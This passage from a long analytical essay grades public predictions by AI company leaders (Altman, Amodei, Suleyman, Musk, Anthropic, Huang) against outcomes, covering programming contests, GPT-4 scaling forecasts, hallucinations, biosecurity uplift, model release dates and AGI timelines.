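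The OpenAI entry combined several models. GPT-5 solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest after nine submissions. Wrong submissions add to a team's time, but the ICPC ranks teams first by problems solved and then by time, so the extra attempts couldn't have moved OpenAI out of first place. An OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025) that the models could run their code but had no internet access. A human team has three people and one computer.

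The ICPC result shows that OpenAI's system could beat the best university teams. It does not confirm Altman's claim about being the best in the world, because the best individual programmers are mostly not students. OpenAI's system also came sixth at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

A single contest is also a noisy measure of who is best. On 14 December 2025, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people. It made thousands of calls to OpenAI's and Google's models, costing about $1,300 in total, and found a method that the problem's author hadn't anticipated. But its rating over all its contests would have placed it 66th among active human competitors. The win and the rating support different answers to whether AI was number one at the end of 2025.

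The better evidence suggests that OpenAI missed Altman's deadline. In the summer of 2026 it won both AtCoder finals. In the algorithmic final it scored 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300 and solved two problems that none of the 12 humans solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) quotes Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, as saying that the company couldn't have solved most of those problems six months earlier. Altman's deadline passed around then. The problems were unusually hard, but a system that couldn't solve most of them probably wasn't the world's best programmer.

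If Altman had said "we'll hit number one" without the "maybe", his forecast would have missed by about half a year. Its slip ratio would have been about 1.6, close to that of Amodei's SWE-bench forecast.

### The forecasts in the GPT-4 report

OpenAI had made much more careful predictions two years earlier. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published with the model in 2023, describes how the company predicted some of GPT-4's results from much smaller training runs. OpenAI did this because a company can't afford to train its largest model many times, so it needs to know beforehand whether the design will work.

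The simplest prediction was of the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next piece of a text. OpenAI trained small models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted their results to the curve

loss = a × C^b + c

where C is the computing power used in training, b is negative and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1.0 and that the loss above this floor halves with each hundredfold increase in computing power. If a model with a ten-thousandth of the final computing power has a loss of 1.8, it is 0.8 above the floor. Two halvings reduce that to 0.2, so the full model should have a loss of 1.2. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and tested it on internal company code that was not in the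 training data. The prediction was very accurate.

Few customers care about loss, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. Ordinary scores are hard to extrapolate because small models score close to zero. OpenAI used the logarithm of the success rate instead, and fitted

−(average log of success rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are constants estimated from the smaller models. To see why this helps, imagine three models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, that solve an exercise 0.1, 1 and 5 percent of the time. On an ordinary chart all three look like failures. The negative logarithm, however, falls by about a third at each step. If that continues for another three steps, the success rate reaches about 40 percent. What would have looked like a sudden leap was predictable from the early models.

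The method needed exercises that small models solved at least occasionally. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, it predicted GPT-4's results very accurately on the third-easiest group and almost as accurately on most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

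Other abilities didn't follow a smooth curve. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it won. Someone who wins $5 on a bet with a high chance of losing $100 still made a bad decision. GPT-4 did very well at this, although earlier models had done worse as they got larger and anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

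OpenAI's forecasts don't count toward the totals because the company registered them internally and published them only with the results, so no outsider could have checked them in advance. OpenAI also chose which group of exercises to show in its chart. Still, the forecasts are evidence that insiders can predict some things well when they control the conditions.

Amodei had much less evidence for his forecast in the interview. He extended a trend over time in the scores of models that several companies had trained by different methods, on a test that had changed during the year. OpenAI compared models trained in the same way with different amounts of computing power. Later training methods have made such comparisons harder. Altman told the Tokyo audience that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which rewards them for good answers, improved them in some areas but not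 all.

The GPT-4 method estimates how well a model will perform when trained with a given amount of computing power, assuming the company's training method stays the same. It doesn't give a date, so to predict a score for November 2025, Amodei also had to guess how much his competitors would spend, which new methods they would find and when they would release the results.

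## Predictions made from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 extended only to the end of a training run that the company controlled. Between 2019 and 2023, AI leaders also made public predictions two to five years ahead, and most of the predicted dates have now passed. They made a few of these predictions before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew in the press and investors, so they had less to gain from naming a bold date.

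### Before ChatGPT

Dated claims from those early years are rare. In February 2019 OpenAI described a language model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version because of concerns about misuse. In an August 2023 interview, Patel suggested to Amodei, a co-author of the announcement, that the fear now looked laughable. Amodei answered that he and his co-authors had called the decision an experiment and hadn't known how dangerous the model was. OpenAI gave no date by which such a model might do harm, so the warning can't be graded. In July 2020, when programmers were marvelling at GPT-3, Altman wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much", a cautious claim that also had no date.

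In a New York Times interview, reprinted by the Irish Times as *Elon Musk*, Musk said AI would become "vastly smarter than humans" and put the time frame at "less than five years from now". He added that this didn't mean "everything goes to hell", only that things would "get unstable or weird". He introduced the date with "I think", so it is a forecast. The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk* (2020) dates the interview to the last weekend of July 2020, so the deadline was late July 2025.

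The forecast was wrong. That same July, a human programmer beat OpenAI's model in the AtCoder heuristic final, and GPT-5, released weeks later, had a time horizon of about two hours. Even in late 2026, after AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, none of the models Epoch AI tried met its standard for an employee. The slip ratio is therefore at least 1.3. The totals exclude this miss because Musk was running Tesla and SpaceX at the time, although he said his confidence came from working with AI at Tesla.

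Two years later, Musk predicted human-level AI by 2029, a weaker claim with a later date. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. That claim is still open and doesn't count either. Musk has since moved his dates earlier again, so they haven't only moved later.

Insiders also had expectations that they didn't publish. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei recalled that when he first saw in 2019 how models improved with scale, he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the improvement would lead to what he hoped for. A recollection seven years later can't count as a forecast, though the estimate would look like good foresight if he had published it at the time.

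### Legal documents and medical advice

Altman wrote in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, published on 16 March 2021, that within five years "computer programs that can think will read legal documents and give medical advice". The sentence has no hedge, and the deadline was 16 March 2026.

Taken in its ordinary sense, the prediction came true early. GPT-4, released two years after the essay, could summarise a contract and scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam. In January 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for health questions and reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. If GPT-4's release counts as the date the prediction came true, the slip ratio is 0.4.

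*Sam Altman*, an anonymous scorecard from Boys Who Cried AI, nevertheless grades the claim incorrect on the grounds that no AI does this work reliably at a professional standard without human oversight. Altman didn't mention oversight or a professional standard, so the scorecard is grading a stronger claim than the one he made. It also counts the lack of assembly-line robots against him, though he gave those a decade, until March 2031.

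The scorecard does identify a real weakness in the prediction, since programs could arguably do both things before Altman wrote. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for infections, and law firms were already using software to search contracts in 2021. The words "that can think" might exclude those older programs, but no one can test whether a program thinks. The prediction counts as a hit, although on the loosest reading it was already true when he made it.

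Altman was less accurate about the order of events. He expected new scientific discoveries in the decades after the assembly-line work, that is, after 2031. OpenAI's models were proving old conjectures by October 2026, while the assembly-line prediction was still open.

### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes with confidence, such as an invented court case. In June 2023 Altman expected the problem to be much smaller in "a year and a half, two years", and said people would no longer be talking about it by then (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt*). One expert in the same article called the problem unfixable. Suleyman, then running Inflection, predicted the same year that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. On a generous reading, Altman's deadline is June 2025 and Suleyman's is 31 December 2025.

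Progress before Altman's deadline was uneven. On OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, its o1 model hallucinated 16 percent of the time, but the newer o3, released in April 2025, did so 33 percent of the time. Hallucination was still under discussion in September, when OpenAI published *Why language models hallucinate*.

OpenAI blamed the way companies test their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than the zero it gets for admitting ignorance. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above

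c ÷ (1 + c).

With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

OpenAI's figures show how much difference abstaining makes. On a set of factual questions, the older small model o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined 1 percent. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined 52 percent. Its share of wrong answers was about a third of o4-mini's, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates are far higher than in everyday use, especially when a model can search the web.

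Mistakes still reached paying customers. The consultancy Deloitte had to reissue a report for the Australian government after using AI to help write it. Willison (2025) reproduced the note in the new version, dated 26 September, in which Deloitte admits to errors in the citations, the reference list and the summary of a court case.

Suleyman's forecast was wrong. When he looked ahead to 2025 in *Mustafa Suleyman: Agents of action*, he still called hallucinations "a critical blocker" for the adoption of AI, though he expected enormous progress that year. By November 2025, traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, put the chance of a fix at 8 percent. One trader complained that there would never be a clear moment when everyone agreed the problem was solved. "Largely eliminated" is open to the same complaint, but a model that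 gets a quarter of a test wrong clearly doesn't meet that standard.

Altman's claim is harder to grade because "much better" has no threshold, and many users would agree that 2025's models were much better than 2023's. His prediction that people would have stopped talking about hallucinations can be checked, and it was wrong. The totals therefore also count his claim as a miss.

### Help with biological attacks

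Amodei told Patel that models could sometimes supply the specialist knowledge, missing from textbooks, that a biological attack requires, but that they also hallucinated, which was "the thing that's keeping us safe". If so, reducing hallucinations, as Altman and Suleyman wanted to do, would increase the risk of such an attack.

Amodei had raised the danger in the Senate on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he extrapolated from six months of work with biosecurity experts. He saw "a substantial risk" that, if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, greatly widening the range of people able to attempt a large-scale attack. The spoken passage in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* doesn't include this condition, so the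 warning sounds more definite there.

Anthropic sorts its models into safety levels, and in March 2025 it was still at level two, as Froman noted at the Council on Foreign Relations. On 22 May 2025, 22 months after the testimony, it released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections, which are for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, but had not established that it did. OpenAI took the same step on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as "High" risk in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

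Both companies therefore became worried at about the time Amodei had predicted. This supports his prediction less than it seems to, because the companies wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and had reason to be cautious when unsure. In one of Anthropic's trials, people who used Opus 4 to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet, but writing a plan is much easier than doing the laboratory work.

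In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI or just the internet for a series of laboratory tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models evidently didn't fill in all the missing pieces for beginners. The trial can't show what the much stronger models of July 2026, when Amodei's three years ran out, could have done without safeguards.

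Amodei's testimony can't be graded, because he warned of a risk that depended on safeguards, which companies then introduced. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't refute him. He gave Patel a rough probability, "it could be 50-50", but a 50% forecast gets the same score whether or not the event happens. The testimony was good advice to senators about when to be ready.

### A generally well-educated human

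In the same interview, Patel asked Amodei when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei said a model might seem "basically like a generally well educated human" if you talked to it "for an hour or so", and added, "I think that could happen in two or three years". That range ended in August 2026.

Amodei's statement counts as a forecast even though he said "could", which is normally a hedge. He called a slowdown for safety reasons "the main reason it wouldn't happen", so he evidently expected it to happen otherwise. A stricter grader could leave it out.

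The closest thing to a formal test is the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave judges five minutes. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a humanlike character. With the same instructions, the rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 was 56 percent. The rate for GPT-4o, which served as a baseline, was 21 percent, slightly lower than for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

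GPT-4o knew far more than ELIZA, so the test can't be measuring education. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises tests this short as too easy and points out that a perfect imitation should score 50 percent, because a machine can't be more human than a human. By that logic, a score of 73 percent reflects the judges' idea of a person as much as it reflects the model. The test also lasted five minutes, whereas Amodei's prediction specified an hour.

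The idea that a model would fool anyone came from other people's retellings of the forecast, and Amodei hadn't claimed it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* retells the forecast as a prediction about a model and an educated person, that it would be "hard to tell them apart." An hour's conversation can easily show that a model isn't human because it knows more law and chemistry than any one person would, but that knowledge would hardly make it less educated. Patel thought in early 2026 that the forecast had been basically accurate, and it is a hit, with a slip ratio of at most about 0.85. Amodei said models had progressed roughly as he had expected, from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a smart college student and on to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work.

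Amodei's forecast wasn't daring, since Suleyman had written a few weeks earlier that AI had "arguably" already passed the Turing test. Amodei was more perceptive in warning Patel that a model could sound educated without changing the economy much, because companies would need time to fit it into their work. The 2026 survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues supports that warning.

### A million dollars and a thousandfold

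In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (14 July 2023), Suleyman proposed a replacement for the Turing test, which he thought had outlived its use. An AI would get $100,000 and a few months to make $1 million on a retail website. It would have to design a product, negotiate with manufacturers and run the marketing, but a person could approve some steps, open the bank account and sign contracts. Suleyman wrote that this "could be as little as two years away".

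In 80,000 Hours' *Getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Rob Wiblin asked Suleyman about the forecast. Suleyman stressed that he had called it plausible "with minor human oversight", a condition that press reports had dropped. The claim can't be graded because "could be as little as" is a hedge. The test is unusually concrete, but it doesn't specify whether the $1 million is sales or profit, which can differ greatly in retail.

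The evidence suggests AI was far from passing in July 2025. That spring, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. In December, when Bloomberg (2025) asked Suleyman whether Microsoft's agent could book tickets or buy a gift, he said, "It doesn't always get it right", and that the agent wasn't generally available yet. By then he had already made another two-year prediction. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI actions* reports that after joining Microsoft in 2024, he expected mostly autonomous models within two years but thought consistent ones would take two more generations and up to 100 times the computing power.

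Suleyman also told Wiblin that companies would be training models "1,000x larger" within three years, and that Inflection's would be 100 times larger than the leading models of the day within 18 months. In his Senate testimony, Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year and that chip speed was doubling every one to two years. Together, those rates give growth of 2.8- to 10-fold a year, or 23- to 1,000-fold over three years. Suleyman's figure for the industry was at the top of that range. His figure for Inflection required growth of about 22-fold a year, more than twice Amodei's fastest rate.

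Inflection never trained such a model. Suleyman left for Microsoft about six months after making the prediction, and the company stopped competing at the frontier, so this is a miss, though it counts as a company goal. The claim about the industry came due in September 2026 but can't be graded, because "larger" could refer to the size of the model or to the computing power used to train it, and the leading companies rarely publish either.

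### Whether vague claims earn cheap hits

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Latest deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | March 2021 | Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Hit |
| Altman | June 2023 | Hallucinations stop being a topic | June 2025 | Miss |
| Suleyman | 2023 | Hallucinations largely eliminated | December 2025 | Miss |
| Suleyman | July 2023 | AI makes $1 million from $100,000 | July 2025 | Ungradable |
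| Amodei | July 2023 | Substantial risk that AI fills the gaps in planning a biological attack | July 2026 | Ungradable |
| Amodei | August 2023 | A model resembles a well-educated person for an hour | August 2026 | Hit |
| Suleyman | September 2023 | Inflection trains models 100 times larger | March 2025 | Miss (company goal) |
| Suleyman | September 2023 | Models 1,000 times larger across the industry | September 2026 | Ungradable |

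Both hits were claims with no threshold, while the one gradable claim with an exact number failed. Vague claims can still fail, as Musk's "vastly smarter" did, but the comparison favours them. Graders call a vague claim a hit when it comes true on some reasonable reading, but when it doesn't, they often can't agree on what it meant and mark it ungradable.

Under the logarithmic score, a correct prediction gives a forecaster little advantage over a sceptic who also thought the event likely. Suppose that in 2021 Altman was 99 percent sure that programs would give some kind of medical advice by 2026, and a sceptic was 90 percent sure. When it happens, Altman leads by log₂(0.99 ÷ 0.90), or about 0.14 bits. Now suppose he had predicted AI doctors working without oversight, at 60 percent, and the sceptic had said 10 percent. If he had been right, he would have led by log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.6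 bits, nearly 19 times as much.

Public lists of failures have the opposite bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 44 failed statements since 1950, including Musk's from 2020, and finds that only two were too pessimistic. One was by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, about chess computers, and the other by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expected the era of deep learning to end by 2020. A list of missed deadlines will nearly always show this pattern because it leaves out predictions that came true early. If someone predicts a breakthrough by 2028 and it happens in 2026, the prediction was too cautious but still met its deadline.

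## Model release dates and deadlines for human-level AI

An AI company's leaders ought to predict their own releases better than anything else, because they know how training is going and choose the launch date. Nobody has that kind of control over when AI will reach human level, so a leader who misjudges launches will probably do worse at predicting it.

### Promised and actual release dates

The best-known launch promises since 2024 were for Musk's Grok 3 and Grok 5, OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Musk promised Grok 3 in a post on X, and Altman gave OpenAI's dates on X and on the company's podcast. The table also includes two smaller xAI promises for comparison. The deadline for a "summer" promise is 22 September, when the season ended.

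| Model | Promise made | Latest deadline | Released | Slip | Slip ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | July 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 7 weeks late | 1.3 | Miss |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | June 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 7 weeks early | 0.5 | Hit |
| GPT-5 | June 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 weeks early | 0.5 | Hit |
| xAI's coding model | July 2025 | 31 August 2025 | 28 August 2025 | 3 days early | 0.9 | Hit |
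| Grok 5 | August 2025 | 31 December 2025 | Not released | At least 48 weeks late | At least 3.3 | Miss |
| Grok 5 | November 2025 | 31 March 2026 | Not released | At least 35 weeks late | At least 2.8 | Miss |
| Grok 4.6 | 4 August 2026 | 16 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 4 days early | 0.7 | Hit |
| Grok 5 | 4 August 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Not released | None yet | None yet | Open |

OpenAI's two hits look better than they should, because both were wide windows that Altman announced about eight weeks before launch, when the models must have been close to finished. OpenAI also missed an earlier target for its open-weight model. Altman announced the model on 31 March 2025 for "the coming months", and on 10 June he told people to expect it later in the summer but not in June, which had evidently been the plan. The model came out five weeks after the end of June, a ratio of 1.4 measured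 from the March announcement. The totals exclude the June target because Altman revealed it only when he dropped it.

Musk first promised Grok 5 just after OpenAI launched GPT-5. Deccan Chronicle's *Grok 4 Is Smarter Than GPT-5* quotes him as saying it would be out "before the end of this year" and would be "crushingly good". By November 2025 the target had moved to the first quarter of 2026. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reported on 7 December 2026 that Grok 5 had still not been released and that several versions of its predecessor, Grok 4.8, were in testing.

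Musk seems to have given up on the latest date too. Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that SpaceX said on an investor call in August 2026 that it planned to release Grok 5 within the year. On 10 November, Musk said that it might take another two or three months, which would put the release at 10 January 2027 or later. SpaceX has until 31 December to meet its August target, but is now unlikely to do so.

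xAI could have kept the August promise in name. It released Grok 4.6 and 4.7 after making it, and could have called either of them Grok 5. Musk has kept that name for something much bigger. He described Grok 5 in November 2025 as a model with 6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which was twice the size of the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion. The delay therefore reflects how ambitious the plan was as well as how badly Musk judged the schedule, although he chose both the plan and the date.

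Musk's promises have been much more accurate when they looked only a few weeks ahead. In late July 2026, he expected Grok 4.6 around 7 August (Mullick, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*, 2026). He changed this to the following week on the investor call, and xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released the model on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) recorded the promise of a coding model in July, and that model also came out on time, three days before the deadline. A few weeks before a release, the company has usually finished the main training and has only tests and adjustments left.

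In June 2026 Musk said that xAI would release a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5 came out in July, 4.6 in August and 4.7 by late October, but 4.8 was still in testing in December. Three general releases in five months don't meet a monthly schedule, so xAI missed this goal if Musk meant the numbered models.

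### The reasons companies gave

In April 2025, Altman said OpenAI was rearranging its releases and that GPT-5 was still a few months away. He explained that combining the company's quick chat models with its slower reasoning models in GPT-5 had proved harder than expected. He also thought OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than first planned, and he wanted enough computing power ready for the demand.

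OpenAI delayed the open-weight model twice. In June, Altman said that the research team had found something unexpected that was worth waiting for. In July, days before a planned launch, he postponed it again for more safety tests. Those tests matter more for an open-weight model than for ChatGPT because OpenAI can correct a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT on its own computers but can't recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

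xAI's main explanation in 2026 was that it had rebuilt its software. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the company replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used tools for training and running models, with its own systems written in C and C++. It also heavily revised the examples it uses to teach the model how to respond. The rewrite took six to eight months, by Musk's account in 新智元. Work like this delays the current model in return for faster progress on later ones, so a leader who approves it halfway through a project makes his own earlier date obsolete.

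The plan for Grok 5 also grew. In April 2026 Musk said that xAI was training seven models at its Colossus II data centre, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't specify which would become Grok 5. In August he said the company intended to train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. A shortage of chips is a less likely cause of the delay. SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power from the same site, in a deal involving about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and it would be unlikely to rent so many to a competitor if it lacked chips for its own most important model.

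These explanations come from the people who missed the dates, and most are flattering. Leaders can more easily announce that they found a way to improve a model than admit that it was disappointing. Musk was unusually frank in November when he said that Grok 4.8 did not yet impress him and would not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But even if every explanation is true, difficult integration, late testing and growing plans are routine in software projects, and a forecaster could have allowed for them without knowing which would occur.

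### Musk's dates for smarter-than-human AI

Musk has given more dates for human-level AI than any other company leader. Four of his claims since founding xAI show how the dates moved. The first two come from posts and talks that Taylor collected, and Musk made the last at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

| Date | Claim | Latest deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 31 December 2025 | Miss |
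| June 2025 | Digital superintelligence may come this year, otherwise "next year for sure" | 31 December 2026 | Open |
| November 2025 | About a 10 percent chance that Grok 5 will be AGI | Grok 5's release | Open |
| January 2026 | AI might be smarter than any human this year, and will be no later than next year | 31 December 2027 | Open |

Musk's deadline kept moving later. It was almost 22 months away in March 2024, about 18 months away in June 2025, and 23 months away in January 2026. Nearly two years passed between the first claim and the last, and the deadline moved by exactly two years. By Musk's reckoning, AI smarter than any human was no closer in early 2026 than in early 2024, though AI had improved greatly in between. His 2020 remark, which gave AI less than five years, implied a deadline of July 2025.

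Musk's June 2025 claim was about digital superintelligence, which, as he defined it, is harder to reach than being smarter than a person overall, so a later date was reasonable. His January 2026 claim returned to roughly the 2024 standard, so a harder target doesn't justify its later date.

The claim about Grok 5 differs because it includes a probability. In September 2025 Musk said that xAI had a chance of reaching AGI with the model and added, "Never thought that before", according to The Independent. Two months later he put the chance at about 10 percent. That estimate is hard to reconcile with "next year for sure" unless he expected a different model to succeed. Grok 5 was then due by the end of March 2026, so another system would have had to become superintelligent in the remaining nine months of the year.

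Musk risks little by giving Grok 5 a 10 percent chance of being AGI. If it comes out and isn't AGI, he gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01 and loses only 0.15 bits under the logarithmic score. If it is AGI, he scores 0.81 and loses 3.3 bits, but few people would remember his forecast as a failure. The forecast can't be scored until someone decides whether Grok 5 is AGI, and Musk didn't specify a test for that.

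### Grading "smarter than any single human"

The claim about 2025 failed according to public scorecards, though they differ on how clearly it failed. AI Forecast Ledger lists it as missed. Taylor graded it "mostly false" and cautioned that it was difficult to evaluate because of AI's "jagged capabilities", meaning that it is superb at some tasks and poor at others.

The difficulty is real. Suppose we score a person and a model out of 100 on three abilities. These numbers are invented.

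| Ability | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 60 | 95 |
| Contest mathematics | 70 | 95 |
| Running a small shop | 80 | 20 |
| Plain average | 70 | 70 |

With equal weights they tie. If mathematics counts double, the model wins by 76 to 70. If the shop counts double, the person wins by about 73 to 58. The scores don't determine which weights are right, so two honest graders could disagree about whether the model was smarter. People have uneven abilities too, but the gaps are smaller. Anyone who can solve olympiad problems can usually also order stock for a shop, but we can't infer the same about a model.

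There is still a good case for counting the prediction as a miss. Musk compared AI with "any single human", so the model had to outdo the most capable person, not just an average one. At the end of 2025, the best model had a time horizon of a little over five hours, and Claude had lost money running an office shop that spring. Few people would call someone with those results the smartest person alive, however much that person knew. Anyone who disagrees would have to state how they weighted different abilities, and would have to give practical judgement very little weight. Since AI still falls short of the standard a year later, the slip ratio is at least 1.5.

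The superintelligence claim is easier to judge because "smarter than any human at anything" does not depend on how different abilities are weighted. A single ability at which people do better is enough to refute it. METR found in November 2026 that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and there are surely many other examples. The deadline is 31 December, but the claim will almost certainly fail.

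### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, in advice to the White House on AI policy, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. If "early 2027" means the first third of the year, the forecast's deadline is 30 April 2027, less than five months away. Unlike Musk, Anthropic listed four abilities such a system would have, and a grader can check each one.

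**Nobel-level intellect in most disciplines.** AI has made progress towards this standard but hasn't shown that it meets it in most of the disciplines Anthropic gave as examples: biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It now meets the standard in mathematics and the theoretical part of computer science, where it has settled problems that defeated specialists for decades. It hasn't shown the same ability in biology or engineering, where new ideas have to survive experiments. Prizewinning scientists also have to choose good questions, and when models designed tests for other AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

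Anthropic could reply that it wrote about "intellectual capabilities", not discoveries. A model might reason about biology as well as a laureate and still have made no discoveries, because experiments take years. This reading is fair, but it makes the condition nearly impossible to check by April, since a laureate's reasoning is known mainly through the discoveries it led to.

Anthropic predicted that models would be able to use every interface that a person uses for digital work, including text, sound, video, the mouse and keyboard, and the web. At the time, OpenAI's Operator still failed most of the tasks in OSWorld. Agents have since become much more versatile. In November 2026, EconoTimes covered accounts from Grok users of one agent that telephoned a dental insurer and another that booked an appointment through a browser. Those are anecdotes, but they involve two quite different interfaces.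 Models can probably operate nearly all the common interfaces by now, but the prediction was for all interfaces, and a model that can operate a program can't necessarily do a job with it.

Anthropic's third condition is the ability to reason independently through complex tasks over "hours, days, or even weeks". METR's time horizons show that models can do this for hours. The evidence that they can do it for days varies with the type of work. Agents often finish a day's worth of well-defined programming, but in October they finished only about a third of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided. Nobody has shown that they can reliably do weeks of ordinary work. The words "or even" suggest that weeks were an upper bound. If so, a system that handled days well would satisfy the condition.

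**Control of physical equipment.** Anthropic forecast that models would be able to operate laboratory instruments, robots and factory tools through a digital connection. This condition was easy to meet from the start, as Google DeepMind introduced Gemini models that controlled robot arms in the same month that Anthropic made its forecast. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had designed thousands of protein-making experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory, which ran them and returned the results. Models have met the condition as written, because it doesn't require a robot to be as dexterous as a person.

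If the deadline were today, the forecast would be rated partly correct. Models have met the physical condition, nearly met the one about interfaces, and met the other two for some kinds of work. The condition about breadth of intellect is the most likely to fail in April. It is also the most subjective, and Anthropic's judgment of it will attract the most attention.

Co-founder Jack Clark repeated the forecast in September 2025, saying he thought a company was still on track to be able to build such a system by the end of 2026 and run many copies of it in 2027. Amodei has since been less definite about the timing. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away but could also be considerably further off. The next month he told Patel that he was about 90 percent sure it would arrive within ten years and had a hunch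 that it would take one to three.

Amodei's February 2026 hunch of one to three years ends in February 2029, almost two years after Anthropic's latest date. Neither of his statements withdrew that date, since both ranges include early 2027. This isn't yet a rolling deadline, because the first deadline hasn't passed. But if powerful AI hasn't arrived by April 2027, Amodei will already have a later range on record, and graders should hold Anthropic to the range it gave the White House.

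### Declaring AGI by changing its meaning

A forecast about "AGI" can come true without any change in the technology if people adopt an easier definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave a clear example when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote on X on 6 September 2026 that OpenAI had trained the model on about 100,000 Nvidia processors, that "AGI has arrived", and that another 400,000 processors were "coming online next". Duprey (2026), in *Jensen Huang Declares “AGI Has Arrived”*, quotes the whole post.

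Eleven days earlier, Huang had told investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". The G in AGI stands for "general", so AGI "for many tasks" is close to a contradiction.

The September post was also Huang's second announcement of the year that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he pointed to the popularity of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and said that AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. That exception undermines the claim, because people run Nvidia, and an AI that can't do so falls short of the industry's usual definition of AGI.

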